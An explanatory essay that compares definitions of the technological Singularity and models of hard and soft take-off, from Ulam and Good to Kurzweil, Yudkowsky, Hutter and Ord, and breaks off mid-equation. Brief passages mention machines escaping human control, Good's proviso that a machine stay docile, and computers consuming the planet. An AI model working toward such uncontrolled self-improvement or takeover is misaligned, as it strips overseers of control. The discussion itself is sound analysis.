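# What "the Singularity" means: event or process, hard or soft take-off

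## Where the word comes from and what it was borrowed to say

The technological Singularity, usually just "the Singularity", is a hypothetical turning point in history caused by machines more intelligent than people. The name dates from the early 1980s, and people have never agreed on what it means. Some use it for an event with a date, and others for a period of years in which change becomes extremely rapid. It has also been used for a limit on what anyone can foresee and for a point on a growth curve. These differences did little harm as long as nearly everyone who used the word placed the Singularity in the future.

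In 2026 the leaders of several technology companies said that the Singularity had begun. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said so on a podcast on 25 July, three days after Elon Musk had posted much the same. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity only "in the foothills". TechSpot (2026) reported that the payments company Stripe had told its investors that the Singularity started on 1 January, while conceding that the term was fuzzy and perhaps overworked. *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reported that Clark told an audience at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in October that the Singularity "is here".

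The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already objected in July, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the leaders then making the claim had defined the term. He tried several definitions, including technology growing beyond human control, people merging with AI, and a future nobody can foresee, and judged that AI in 2026 met none of them. But Altman and Marcus contradict each other only if they mean the same thing by the word, and without a definition from Altman it is hard to tell whether they do. Part of the trouble is that the word already had more than one meaning when it was borrowed for technology.

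### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which an otherwise well-behaved function goes to infinity or has no defined value. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. Its value doubles each time x halves, and at zero it is undefined. If x is the time remaining before some date, 1/x describes a quantity that grows without limit as the date approaches. This is a finite-time singularity, and some models of economic and technological growth contain one. A model can contain one even if nothing in the world follows its formula all the way to that date.

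In physics, the word refers to the centre of a black hole, where general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) gives infinite values for density and the curvature of space-time. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, describes such quantities as "infinite, or rather meaningless", and most physicists take the infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. The event horizon surrounds the centre at some distance and is the boundary within which nothing, not even light, can escape. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon. It limits what people outside can observe and is a point of no return for a traveller who crosses it.

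Someone falling into a black hole may cross its horizon without noticing any change. In 2026, in comments that appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this comparison to suggest that people might enter the Singularity in the same way.

Writers can therefore borrow at least three ideas from mathematics and physics. The mathematical function suggests that some quantity will grow towards infinity. The centre of the black hole suggests a region where familiar measures become meaningless. Eden applies this to intelligence tests, which would be little use for measuring a mind far beyond the people they were made for. The event horizon suggests a prediction horizon, a point past which people living before it cannot foresee events because smarter minds are shaping them. None of these ideas implies the others. For example, a quantity can grow explosively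 along a curve that everyone predicted, and the future can be unpredictable without any unusual growth, as it often is just before a war.

### Ulam's report and Good's argument

The oldest text in this history is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam for his friend, who had worked on the foundations of mathematics, quantum theory and early computers and died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. He wrote that these appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their present form.

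Later authors have relied heavily on that sentence, which is Ulam's paraphrase of an undated conversation with von Neumann. It describes only the appearance of an approaching singularity, whereas Eden takes it as von Neumann's forecast that one would arrive. It also leaves open which of the two men chose the word, and it does not mention intelligent machines. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect.

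"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in the study of functions of complex numbers, and both men would have known it. Within any distance of an essential singularity, however small, a function comes as near as one likes to every possible value, so it neither settles down nor climbs steadily to infinity. If Ulam meant the phrase technically, it suggests wild behaviour and has little to do with growth. But "essential" is also an ordinary adjective, and he did not explain it. Eden argues that the technological use of "singularity" comes from black holes, not mathematics. That origin fits the writers of the 1980s and after much better than it fits two mathematicians in the 1950s, when the phrase "black hole" was not yet in general use.

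The machines came into the story by another route. Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and might take control, and the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records. Good's best-known version came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuits. His argument is short:

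1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes even the cleverest human being in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

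Good did not use the word "singularity", although later summaries, Shivam's among them, present him as having defined it.

The third step has a gap. A machine that outdoes human engineers can design better machines than they can, but it does not obviously follow that it can design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing reasoning in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first machine, it is no more intelligent than the most intelligent machine people can design. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can design one more intelligent than that, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and if every machine uses this ability, each will be more intelligent than the last.

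Machines could keep improving forever without an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, and the gains after that are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, halving each time. Every machine beats its predecessor, but none ever reaches 120. To get from the third step to the fourth, Good needs the gains to stay large. For anything sudden, he also needs the generation time, the time that one round of design takes, to stay short. His premises establish neither. They also describe what would follow from an ultraintelligent machine without showing that anyone will build one, though Chalmers notes that Good expected this to happen by 2000.

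Chalmers restates the argument as a series of premises so that a critic can see exactly what to deny. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than any human. The third is that soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of inclination, or deliberate prevention. He says "soon after" may mean within decades, although some people would say days for the last step. Because the argument allows for both, it is about the outcome and leaves the speed almost entirely open.

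All this assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, disagree. They say that people and machines are not climbing a single ladder, and that AI far exceeds people at some tasks while failing at others that any child can do. Good's first premise mostly withstands this objection, because it requires superiority in every activity, which one can check activity by activity without adding up a total. The objection is more serious for "better machines", because the machines have to be ranked against one another. A defender of Good could replace general intelligence with the one ability that drives the loop, skill at designing AI. The loop would still work, but a machine superb at designing AI might lag behind people elsewhere, so it would no longer follow that human intelligence is left far behind.

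Vinge applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. By his own recollection in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni* that likened the change to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a much wider public with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and predicted the Singularity for 2045.

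### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that is as intelligent as a human being across the board. There is no accepted test for it. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, about AGI, and Fridman's measure was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a billion-dollar value. Huang answered that AGI had already arrived. Fortune (2026) called the measure very unusual.

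Superintelligence is a further stage, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is slightly stricter because it requires the machine to do so in every field. Chalmers compares the gap to the one between a human and a mouse.

Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. It ranges from an AI writing some of its successor's code to AI doing the whole job, with people hardly intervening. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that the industry had not reached the complete version, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers. Much of the argument over whether recursive self-improvement has started is about whether the partial version counts.

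Take-off is the passage from AI at roughly human level to superintelligence. Authors differ over where it starts and ends. Fortune (2025), for instance, describes it as the moment when AI begins to improve itself. That makes take-off an instant rather than a period, and places its start at a point AI might reach well before it matched general human ability. A "hard" take-off is very short, abrupt, or both, and a "soft" one is drawn out, smooth, or both. Length and abruptness are separate properties, since a change can be quick without any sudden jump.

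Whether a change looks sudden depends largely on how the quantity grows. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the time the quantity takes to double, its doubling time, stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. Chalmers quotes an example that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave in 1996. In it, designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves AI programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' work in one year. The following doubling takes six months, and the one after that takes three. The table compares this with slower kinds of growth, all starting from 1.

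| Years elapsed | Linear (adds 1 every two years) | Exponential (doubles every two years) | Faster than exponential (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

The doubling times of 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop the process somewhere, though perhaps only far beyond human capacities. The exponential column has no singularity. Its value is finite on every date, and no point on the curve is special, because its doubling time never changes. Anyone who places the Singularity at some point on an exponential therefore has to choose the threshold by some criterion other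 than the curve itself.

### Four questions for any definition

Eden's group, which began studying the subject in 2009, found that accounts of the Singularity differed on its causes, its timescale, and even whether it was an event or a period. This made them wonder whether the notion was coherent. Judging one definition at a time is easier, and four questions cover most of what matters about each.

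- What changes? Eden lists intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output and the flow of energy among the quantities that different authors say are accelerating, and one of these can surge while another barely moves.
- What threshold counts? Axios describes the Singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, a far lower bar than a machine that outdoes everyone at everything.
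- How long does it take? The answers that Eden collected run from a few hours to several decades.
- What would show that it had happened? In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had produced with the AI model Claude. Two days later Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there were still no cars able to drive themselves in all conditions, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) recounts. Musk's post named no model and offered no specific evidence, and without an agreed definition of superintelligence LeCun's example could not settle the matter either.

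Ulam's sentence is vague on these points. Technology and the human way of life change, and the threshold is that affairs can no longer continue "as we know them", which a historian might say of the Industrial Revolution. He gave no duration and no sign to look for. Good was much more definite about what changes and where the threshold lies. Machine intelligence changes, and the threshold is superiority to every human being in every intellectual activity. An observer could test for this, at least in principle, since a single activity in which the best people still win shows that the machine has not arrived. His argument does not include how long the explosion would then take.

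## Event, period or horizon: what each definition says will happen

Vinge was more willing than Good to guess at dates, and he added a claim about what people living before the Singularity can know. Kurzweil kept the word but shifted the emphasis to the pace of technological change. Nearly every later definition borrows from Vinge or Kurzweil, and both men used the term in more than one sense.

### Vinge: an event, a runaway and a horizon

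In the passage from *Omni* that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints, Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world will then pass far beyond human understanding. Neither prediction involves accelerating progress. Vinge was thinking about what a writer could still imagine, and he remarked that a story set more than a century ahead needed an intervening nuclear war to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

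Vinge added the runaway ten years later, in *Technological Singularity*, where he quoted Good's argument with approval and wrote that each more intelligent generation would come sooner than the last. People would then have to discard their old models of the world. The name therefore covers an event, a process and a limit on prediction. Vinge identified the essence of the Singularity as superhuman intelligence in one place and as the intellectual runaway in another. Suppose engineers built a mind slightly better than the best human one, and it then spent twenty years failing to improve on itself. The Singularity would have happened by the first definition but not by the second.

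The event could happen without AI in the usual sense. Vinge listed four routes: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network and its users might "wake up" as a single mind, people might work so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. He thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building a superhuman AI from nothing.

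This breadth makes the threshold hard to place. Vinge guessed in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If that combination counted as a superhuman intelligence, the event had happened before he wrote the essay, so he cannot have been using test scores as the threshold. He also separated "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might get through a thousand years of thought without reaching one human insight. He never said whether the weak form would be enough for a Singularity.

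Vinge gave firmer dates. A critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge named specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), notes for a conference talk, kept the same window, which has about four years left. In 1993 he wrote of a change "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and asked what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, afterwards. He later allowed that the transition might take years.

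He also described signs that people could look for. As the Singularity approached, automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. If no Singularity was coming, improvements in computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work. However, rapid automation of an ordinary kind would also produce the first two signs. He thought the arrival itself might surprise even the researchers responsible, who might believe they were only adjusting a few parameters.

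Vinge stated the prediction horizon in stronger and weaker forms. In a remark preserved by Elon University, he said things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". But in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) claimed only that what comes afterwards is intrinsically less knowable than what came before. The weaker claim is easy to accept, and would probably have been true of the printing press. In both forms, the horizon is a limit on what forecasters can predict, so its location depends on who is forecasting and when. Vinge said that science-fiction writers had already run into it by 1983. People living through the change might still understand how each month followed from the one before.

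### Kurzweil: a period with a date

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. One paragraph earlier, he calls it a "transforming event". He also used both "event" and "future period" in *The Futurist* in 2006, two sentences apart. He dates the Singularity to 2045.

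The date and the period can stand in one book because 2045 is the year in which, by his forecast, a growing quantity passes a level that he picked. His calculation has three steps:

1. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars will buy about 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second. The world will be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year it will add at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second. Kurzweil estimates the capacity of all living human brains together at about the same figure.
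2. He declines to call this the Singularity, because it does not yet expand human intelligence profoundly.
3. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second. Each year's new computers will then have about a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and that, he says, is profound enough.

It is reasonable to date a period in this way, just as the law in many countries sets adulthood at eighteen although people grow up gradually. But the choice of level needs a reason, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a review by a group that studies AI forecasts, questions this one. If the Singularity is a particular event, it is unclear why it should require a billionfold advantage, or why machines equal to the whole human race would not already cause profound disruption in the early 2030s.

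The 2045 date also depends on Kurzweil's prediction that the doubling time for computing power per dollar will shrink. A billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings. At one doubling a year, the rate he gives for information technology in 2005, it would take thirty years and end in the 2060s. To finish by 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months.

There is a wider gap between the quantity Kurzweil uses to define the Singularity and the one he uses to date it. His definition concerns the pace of technological change, which he measures by how often one fundamental technical approach replaces another. He says this rate doubles every decade. If that continued, the pace in 2045 would be about 23 times that of 2000, which would be extraordinary but far short of the factor of a billion behind his date.

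In a set of questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil treats human-level AI as a precursor and gives a different threshold for the Singularity, the point at which technical progress is too fast for people without enhanced minds to follow. This defines the Singularity better than the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth that he describes elsewhere, because an exponential has no special point of its own and needs a threshold from outside. In his parable of the lily pads, the pads double every few days, and their owner goes on holiday when they cover less than one per cent of the lake, only seven doublings from covering all of it. The growth looks sudden because the lake has a fixed size. For technology, the equivalent of the lake's size is an unenhanced person's ability to keep up. However, no one has measured that ability, and it varies, since many people already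 cannot follow progress in fields that specialists follow with ease.

The emphasis had moved again by 2024, when Kurzweil published *The Singularity is Nearer*. The book describes people connecting their brains to simulated neurons in the cloud, which would multiply the computing power of their minds millions of times, and Kurzweil writes, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." The date is still about 2045, but the change is now to human minds. If machines came to outdo everyone at everything while human brains stayed as they are, Vinge's event would have happened. The threshold Kurzweil described in 2005 might well have been crossed too, since unenhanced people would probably have lost track of progress, but the Singularity as he defined it in 2024 would not have happened.

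The start of the period is no more settled. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, and in 2005 he wrote that the Singularity would begin with the fifth, in which human and machine intelligence merge. In 2024 he wrote that the fifth epoch would arrive when a computer passed a demanding version of the Turing test, which he expects in 2029. To pass, the computer must be taken for a human in written conversation. Together, these statements put the start of the Singularity sixteen years before 2045, the date he gives for it.

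### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky (MIRI, 2007) was frustrated that people conflated such ideas. In a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, he sorted the discussion into three schools and gave a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can forecast fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
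| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind. | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges until it meets physical limits. |

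In the third strong claim, self-improvement works like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers 0.9 further ones on average, a single improvement leads to about ten in all and the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1, there are about 117 in the fiftieth round alone, and the number keeps rising. Yudkowsky separately says that the rounds would run at the speed of electronics rather than human neurons, which supplies the short time between rounds that Good's premises left out.

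Yudkowsky holds that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. In his example, someone extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts both the strong horizon claim, that this future cannot be predicted, and the strong explosion claim, that progress would no longer keep its old pace.

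The first conflict is real, but only for the time beyond the horizon. Someone can consistently use a smooth curve to predict when superhuman minds will arrive and predict nothing after that. Vinge did roughly this when he based his window of 2005 to 2030 on the steady improvement of hardware.

Kurzweil wants forecasts on both sides of the horizon, and he defends them by analogy with a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but we can predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well from the laws of thermodynamics. Similarly, he says, no one can tell which project will succeed, but the overall power of information technology follows a dependable curve. The analogy is reasonable for an industry with thousands of competing projects and human engineers, but weaker once superhuman minds do the work. A gas is predictable because it has a vast number of molecules that keep obeying the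 same laws. A few superhuman systems might not average out, and they might not design technology in the way that produced the old curve.

But the strong horizon claim also goes too far. Yudkowsky shows why with the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. Yet a weak player about to face it could have predicted the result without foreseeing a single move, because everyone knew its goal was to win. Similarly, people who know a superintelligence's goals may be able to predict the outcome without understanding its methods.

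Whether accelerating change conflicts with an explosion depends partly on how time is measured. In Yudkowsky's 1996 example, the AI designers take two years of their own working time for every doubling, but the doublings come closer and closer together on the calendar. Hutter, in a paper discussed below, remarks that Moore's law would then in a sense predict its own breakdown, through a huge acceleration instead of the usually expected slowdown. Someone who expects doublings to keep their current calendar pace therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky, but someone who expects each doubling to keep taking the same amount of work may agree with him.

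The horizon and explosion definitions also conflict. If intelligence will climb until it meets physical limits, then we can predict something about the world after superhuman minds appear, which the strong horizon claim rules out. People who defend both have to weaken the horizon claim, so that we can predict the general direction of the future but not its details.

The schools are more useful for classifying claims than for classifying writers, since one writer can make claims from more than one school. Vinge's 1993 essay describes runaway growth in intelligence as well as a horizon, and Kurzweil, who defines the Singularity as a period, also describes machines redesigning themselves in ever shorter cycles.

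### Sandberg's nine meanings and Eden's three

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compiled nine meanings from the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009). Three describe the shape of growth: it is exponential or faster in *accelerating change*, reaches infinity in finite time in *infinite progress*, and stops speeding up and begins to slow down at an *inflexion point*. Three describe a mechanism: *self-improving technology*, an *intelligence explosion*, or a *complexity disaster*, in which an increasingly interconnected society becomes unstable and ends in crisis. Two describe a new state, the *emergence of superintelligence* and a *phase transition* to a new form of organisation, comparable to the step from single cells to many-celled animals. The ninth is the *prediction horizon*.

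These definitions answer different questions, so one person can hold several at once. Sandberg notes that many writers do, including Vinge. Writers also disagree over whether the important thing is the point in time, its uniqueness in history, the process, or the long trend behind it. A Singularity may be local, when one system or small group pulls ahead, or global, when the whole economy changes.

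The inflexion-point definition differs from the others because it places the Singularity at the beginning of a slowdown. It comes from a logistic curve, on which a quantity grows almost exponentially at first and later levels off below a ceiling. Growth is fastest when the quantity reaches half the ceiling, so this Singularity has an exact date, but nobody on the early part of the curve can work it out without knowing where the ceiling is. Yudkowsky objected that this definition only identifies a moment, with no conclusion drawn from it, so he did not count it as a thesis.

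Eden looked for what the serious accounts have in common and defined a singularity as acceleration plus discontinuity plus superintelligence. According to Eden, this formula uniquely describes every careful account that places a technological singularity before the middle of this century.

Eden's formula excludes some views, including that of the physicist Eric Chaisson. He accepts acceleration and even expects superintelligence, but he sees no reason to think it would matter more than earlier leaps in complexity, such as the emergence of life. That objection makes him a critic of the Singularity under the formula.

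It unifies much less as a definition, because each of the three words has several meanings. The accelerating quantity differs from author to author. "Discontinuity" may mean a break in a graph, a turning point in history or a limit on foresight. Kurzweil denies that the mathematics contains any break and says only that progress will look discontinuous to unenhanced people, but Eden still includes him. Two authors can both satisfy the formula and still answer all four questions differently.

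Acceleration is not always necessary either. Sandberg describes a simple model in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant. Machines eventually overtake humans and become superintelligent without any acceleration. This could still come as a shock, since people may hardly notice differences between machines far below their own level but notice every difference near it. Eden could reply that such a case is not a singularity in the proper sense. Eden's formula would then be a rule about how to use the word, and it would exclude the event Vinge described in 1983, which doesn't need acceleration either.

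Eden's other distinction prevents more misunderstanding. In one scenario software becomes superintelligent, and in the other people do, by merging with technology. Eden associates the first with threats to human survival and the second with the end of disease, ageing and hunger, and complains that the press confuses them. A superhuman program in a data centre would confirm the first scenario but be little evidence either way about the second. The two scenarios are less closely tied to bad and good outcomes than Eden suggests. Vinge feared that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", and thought that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that evolution had shaped by fighting.

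### The view from inside and from outside

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, doubts that there would be one change that everybody would see in the same way, which all the authors above seem to assume. His *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) defines a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, though he expects physics to prevent one in the strict sense. He imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world, running on computers that keep getting faster. The software minds are insiders, and the ordinary human beings watching them are outsiders.

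At first the outsiders can record what happens and study it in slow motion, falling further behind as they do. Then their recording equipment can no longer keep up, and they can measure only coarse statistics. Eventually they may see only noise. Hutter supports this with the information-theoretic result that perfectly compressed data look exactly like random data. A very advanced society would have good reasons to compress its information, so it might look less like a society as it became more efficient.

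The insiders' experience depends on how the extra computing power is used. If it speeds up their minds and their surroundings equally, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If it is used to add inhabitants, the society may invent more each year, but no individual becomes more intelligent. If it speeds up only their minds, they have longer to think about each observation and should make better decisions, although new information seems to them to arrive more slowly. Hutter concludes that computers could speed up without limit, yet perhaps neither insiders nor outsiders would observe an intelligence explosion.

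Whether the Singularity is an event or a process may depend on who is observing it. If the simulated world runs a million times faster than ours, one day on our calendar is more than 2,700 years inside. An outsider would record an abrupt event with a date, while the insiders would live through more history than separates us from classical Athens, perhaps with no day that stood out. Hutter points out that this reverses the case of a black hole, where a traveller falls in within a finite time by his own watch but distant observers never see him finish crossing the horizon. In the simulation, distant observers see everything end within a finite time, while the insiders have an endless future if their speed rises without limit.

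The argument shows that "sudden" means little unless we specify whose clock we are using, but it does not show that there is no fact about whether a Singularity took place. Hutter admits that his scenarios are caricatures, and the most striking one requires everything to speed up together. That would not happen if AI systems had to wait for laboratories, factories and human customers. They would notice the delays, and people would notice the results. Outsiders would also notice if the computers spread by consuming more and more of the planet's matter, in which case Hutter thinks they might only be able to flee. He also accepts that outsiders could see intelligence increase up to a point, which would be enough to establish that Vinge's event had happened.

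Hutter's strict definition also has a weakness, because whether a quantity becomes infinite can depend on the scale. His example is a chess program that improves steadily towards perfect play. If perfect play scores 1, the program's intelligence *I* rises smoothly to 1 and stops. If intelligence is instead measured as 1/(1 − *I*), the program's score goes to infinity at the same moment, though its moves are the same. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, so he sees no real explosion in this case.

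### Which definitions allow a date

| Definition | What changes? | What threshold counts? | How long does it take? | What would show it? | Does it allow a date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence (*Technological Singularity*) | The intelligence of the most capable minds | The first mind beyond the human level | Perhaps days or months; Vinge later allowed years | A mind that clearly surpasses people | Yes; Vinge gave 2005 to 2030 |
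| Prediction horizon (Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction) | What people beforehand can foresee | Smarter minds shape events | It has no duration | Forecasts that fail for this reason | Only the date on which those minds appear |
| Rapid change (*The Six Epochs*) | The pace of technology | Unenhanced people cannot follow it | An open-ended period | People lose track of progress | 2045, by way of computing power |
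| Merger with AI (Kurzweil, 2024) | The power of human minds | Expansion by a factor of millions | Gradual, from the 2030s | People with such minds | About 2045 |
| Intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky) | The ability of minds to improve minds | Each improvement triggers more than one other | Fast, if the rounds run at electronic speed | Gains that sustain themselves | In principle, when the chain takes hold |
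| Inflexion point (Sandberg) | The growth of technology or the economy | Growth at its fastest | An instant | The slowdown afterwards | Only in hindsight |
| Three-part formula (Eden) | Any of several quantities | A discontinuity of some kind | Hours to decades | Depends on the account | Not by itself |
| Infinite change (Hutter) | Any observable quantity | Infinity | Finite outside, perhaps endless inside | Possibly nothing that anyone could recognise | Yes, on the outside clock |

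Kurzweil's date is the easiest to check because anyone can look up how much computing a thousand dollars buys. If the price reached his level on time, that would confirm his hardware forecast but would not show whether human life had changed as he described. Vinge's event, the arrival of a mind beyond the human level, would matter whatever computers cost, but people could agree on its date only if they had first agreed on how to recognise such a mind.

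## Growth that reaches infinity at a definite date

Hutter's definition, an infinite change in finite time, is the strictest so far, because a quantity that merely becomes enormous does not satisfy it. One short equation shows which kinds of growth do:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

A is the quantity that grows, such as a measure of what AI systems can do. dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a positive constant. The exponent r describes how strongly the present level of A drives further growth. Doubling A doubles the speed if r = 1 and quadruples it if r = 2.

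Each doubling of A takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the one before. A has to increase by twice as much, but at each stage it grows 2<sup>r</sup> times as fast as it did at the same stage of the previous doubling.

- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = ½ it takes about 1.41 times as long. Growth is slower than exponential, though it may never stop.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential.
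- If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last. With r = 2 the fraction is a half. Such a series of times has a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. This is a finite-time singularity.

With r = 2, k = 1 and a starting value of 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t). The table compares it with the other two cases.

| Time t | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
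|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

Halfway to the singularity, A has only doubled, while exponential growth would have brought it to 1.65 times its starting value. The two would be hard to tell apart at that point with rough measurements. The singularity also comes later as r approaches 1. With the same k and starting value, it occurs at t = 10 for r = 1.1 and t = 100 for r = 1.01.

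### Why an exponential has no knee

The "knee" where an exponential curve is often said to turn from nearly flat to steep comes from the scale of the graph. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a graph of the first ten years, which goes up to 1,024, the curve seems to bend at about year 7. On a graph of the first twenty years, which goes up to more than a million, it seems to bend at about year 16, and year 10 is only about a thousandth of the way up. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the curve is a straight line. The curve 1/(1 − t) still bends upwards on a logarithmic axis and climbs without limit as t approaches 1, so the date at which it reaches infinity does not depend on the scale of the graph.

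In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh objected to the term because the technological Singularity is not a mathematical one, since many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth. He added that whether growth is exponential depends on how intelligence is measured, because exponential growth on one scale is linear growth on the logarithm of that scale.

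Walsh is right about the mathematics, and he called both points quibbles. They count against anyone who picks a date on an exponential curve and claims that it follows from the curve. They count less against a definition like his own, which places the Singularity at the moment when a machine becomes able to redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, because the kind of growth changes at that moment. That change still depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, so he had to assume that some scale is the reasonable one.

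*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) separates a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it goes to infinity in finite time. The strong definition seems to avoid arguments about how much intelligence is enough for a Singularity, because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every finite level.

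Kendiukhov also calculates a date. In his model, human engineers improve AI exponentially until it equals them. The AI then takes over the engineering, and the growth equation has r = 2. As an illustration, he measures AI by processor speed, doubling every 18 months, and supposes that the human brain is 100 times ahead. AI then draws level after about ten years and reaches infinity about 2.2 years later. If he has misjudged the human lead by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than five years. The exponent matters much more, since with r = 1.1 and the same growth rate at the handover, the last stage would take about 22 years. We can't tell from his data which exponent to use, and processor speed is not the same as skill at AI engineering.

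### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The equation with A<sup>r</sup> suggests that any growth faster than exponential must end in a singularity. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, showed in August 2026 that this is a consequence of choosing a simple power of A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a more general equation, dA/dt = f(A), in which the speed can depend on A in any way at all. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to climb from the starting level A<sub>0</sub> all the way to infinity is the sum of these small times:

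t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A<sub>0</sub> to infinity

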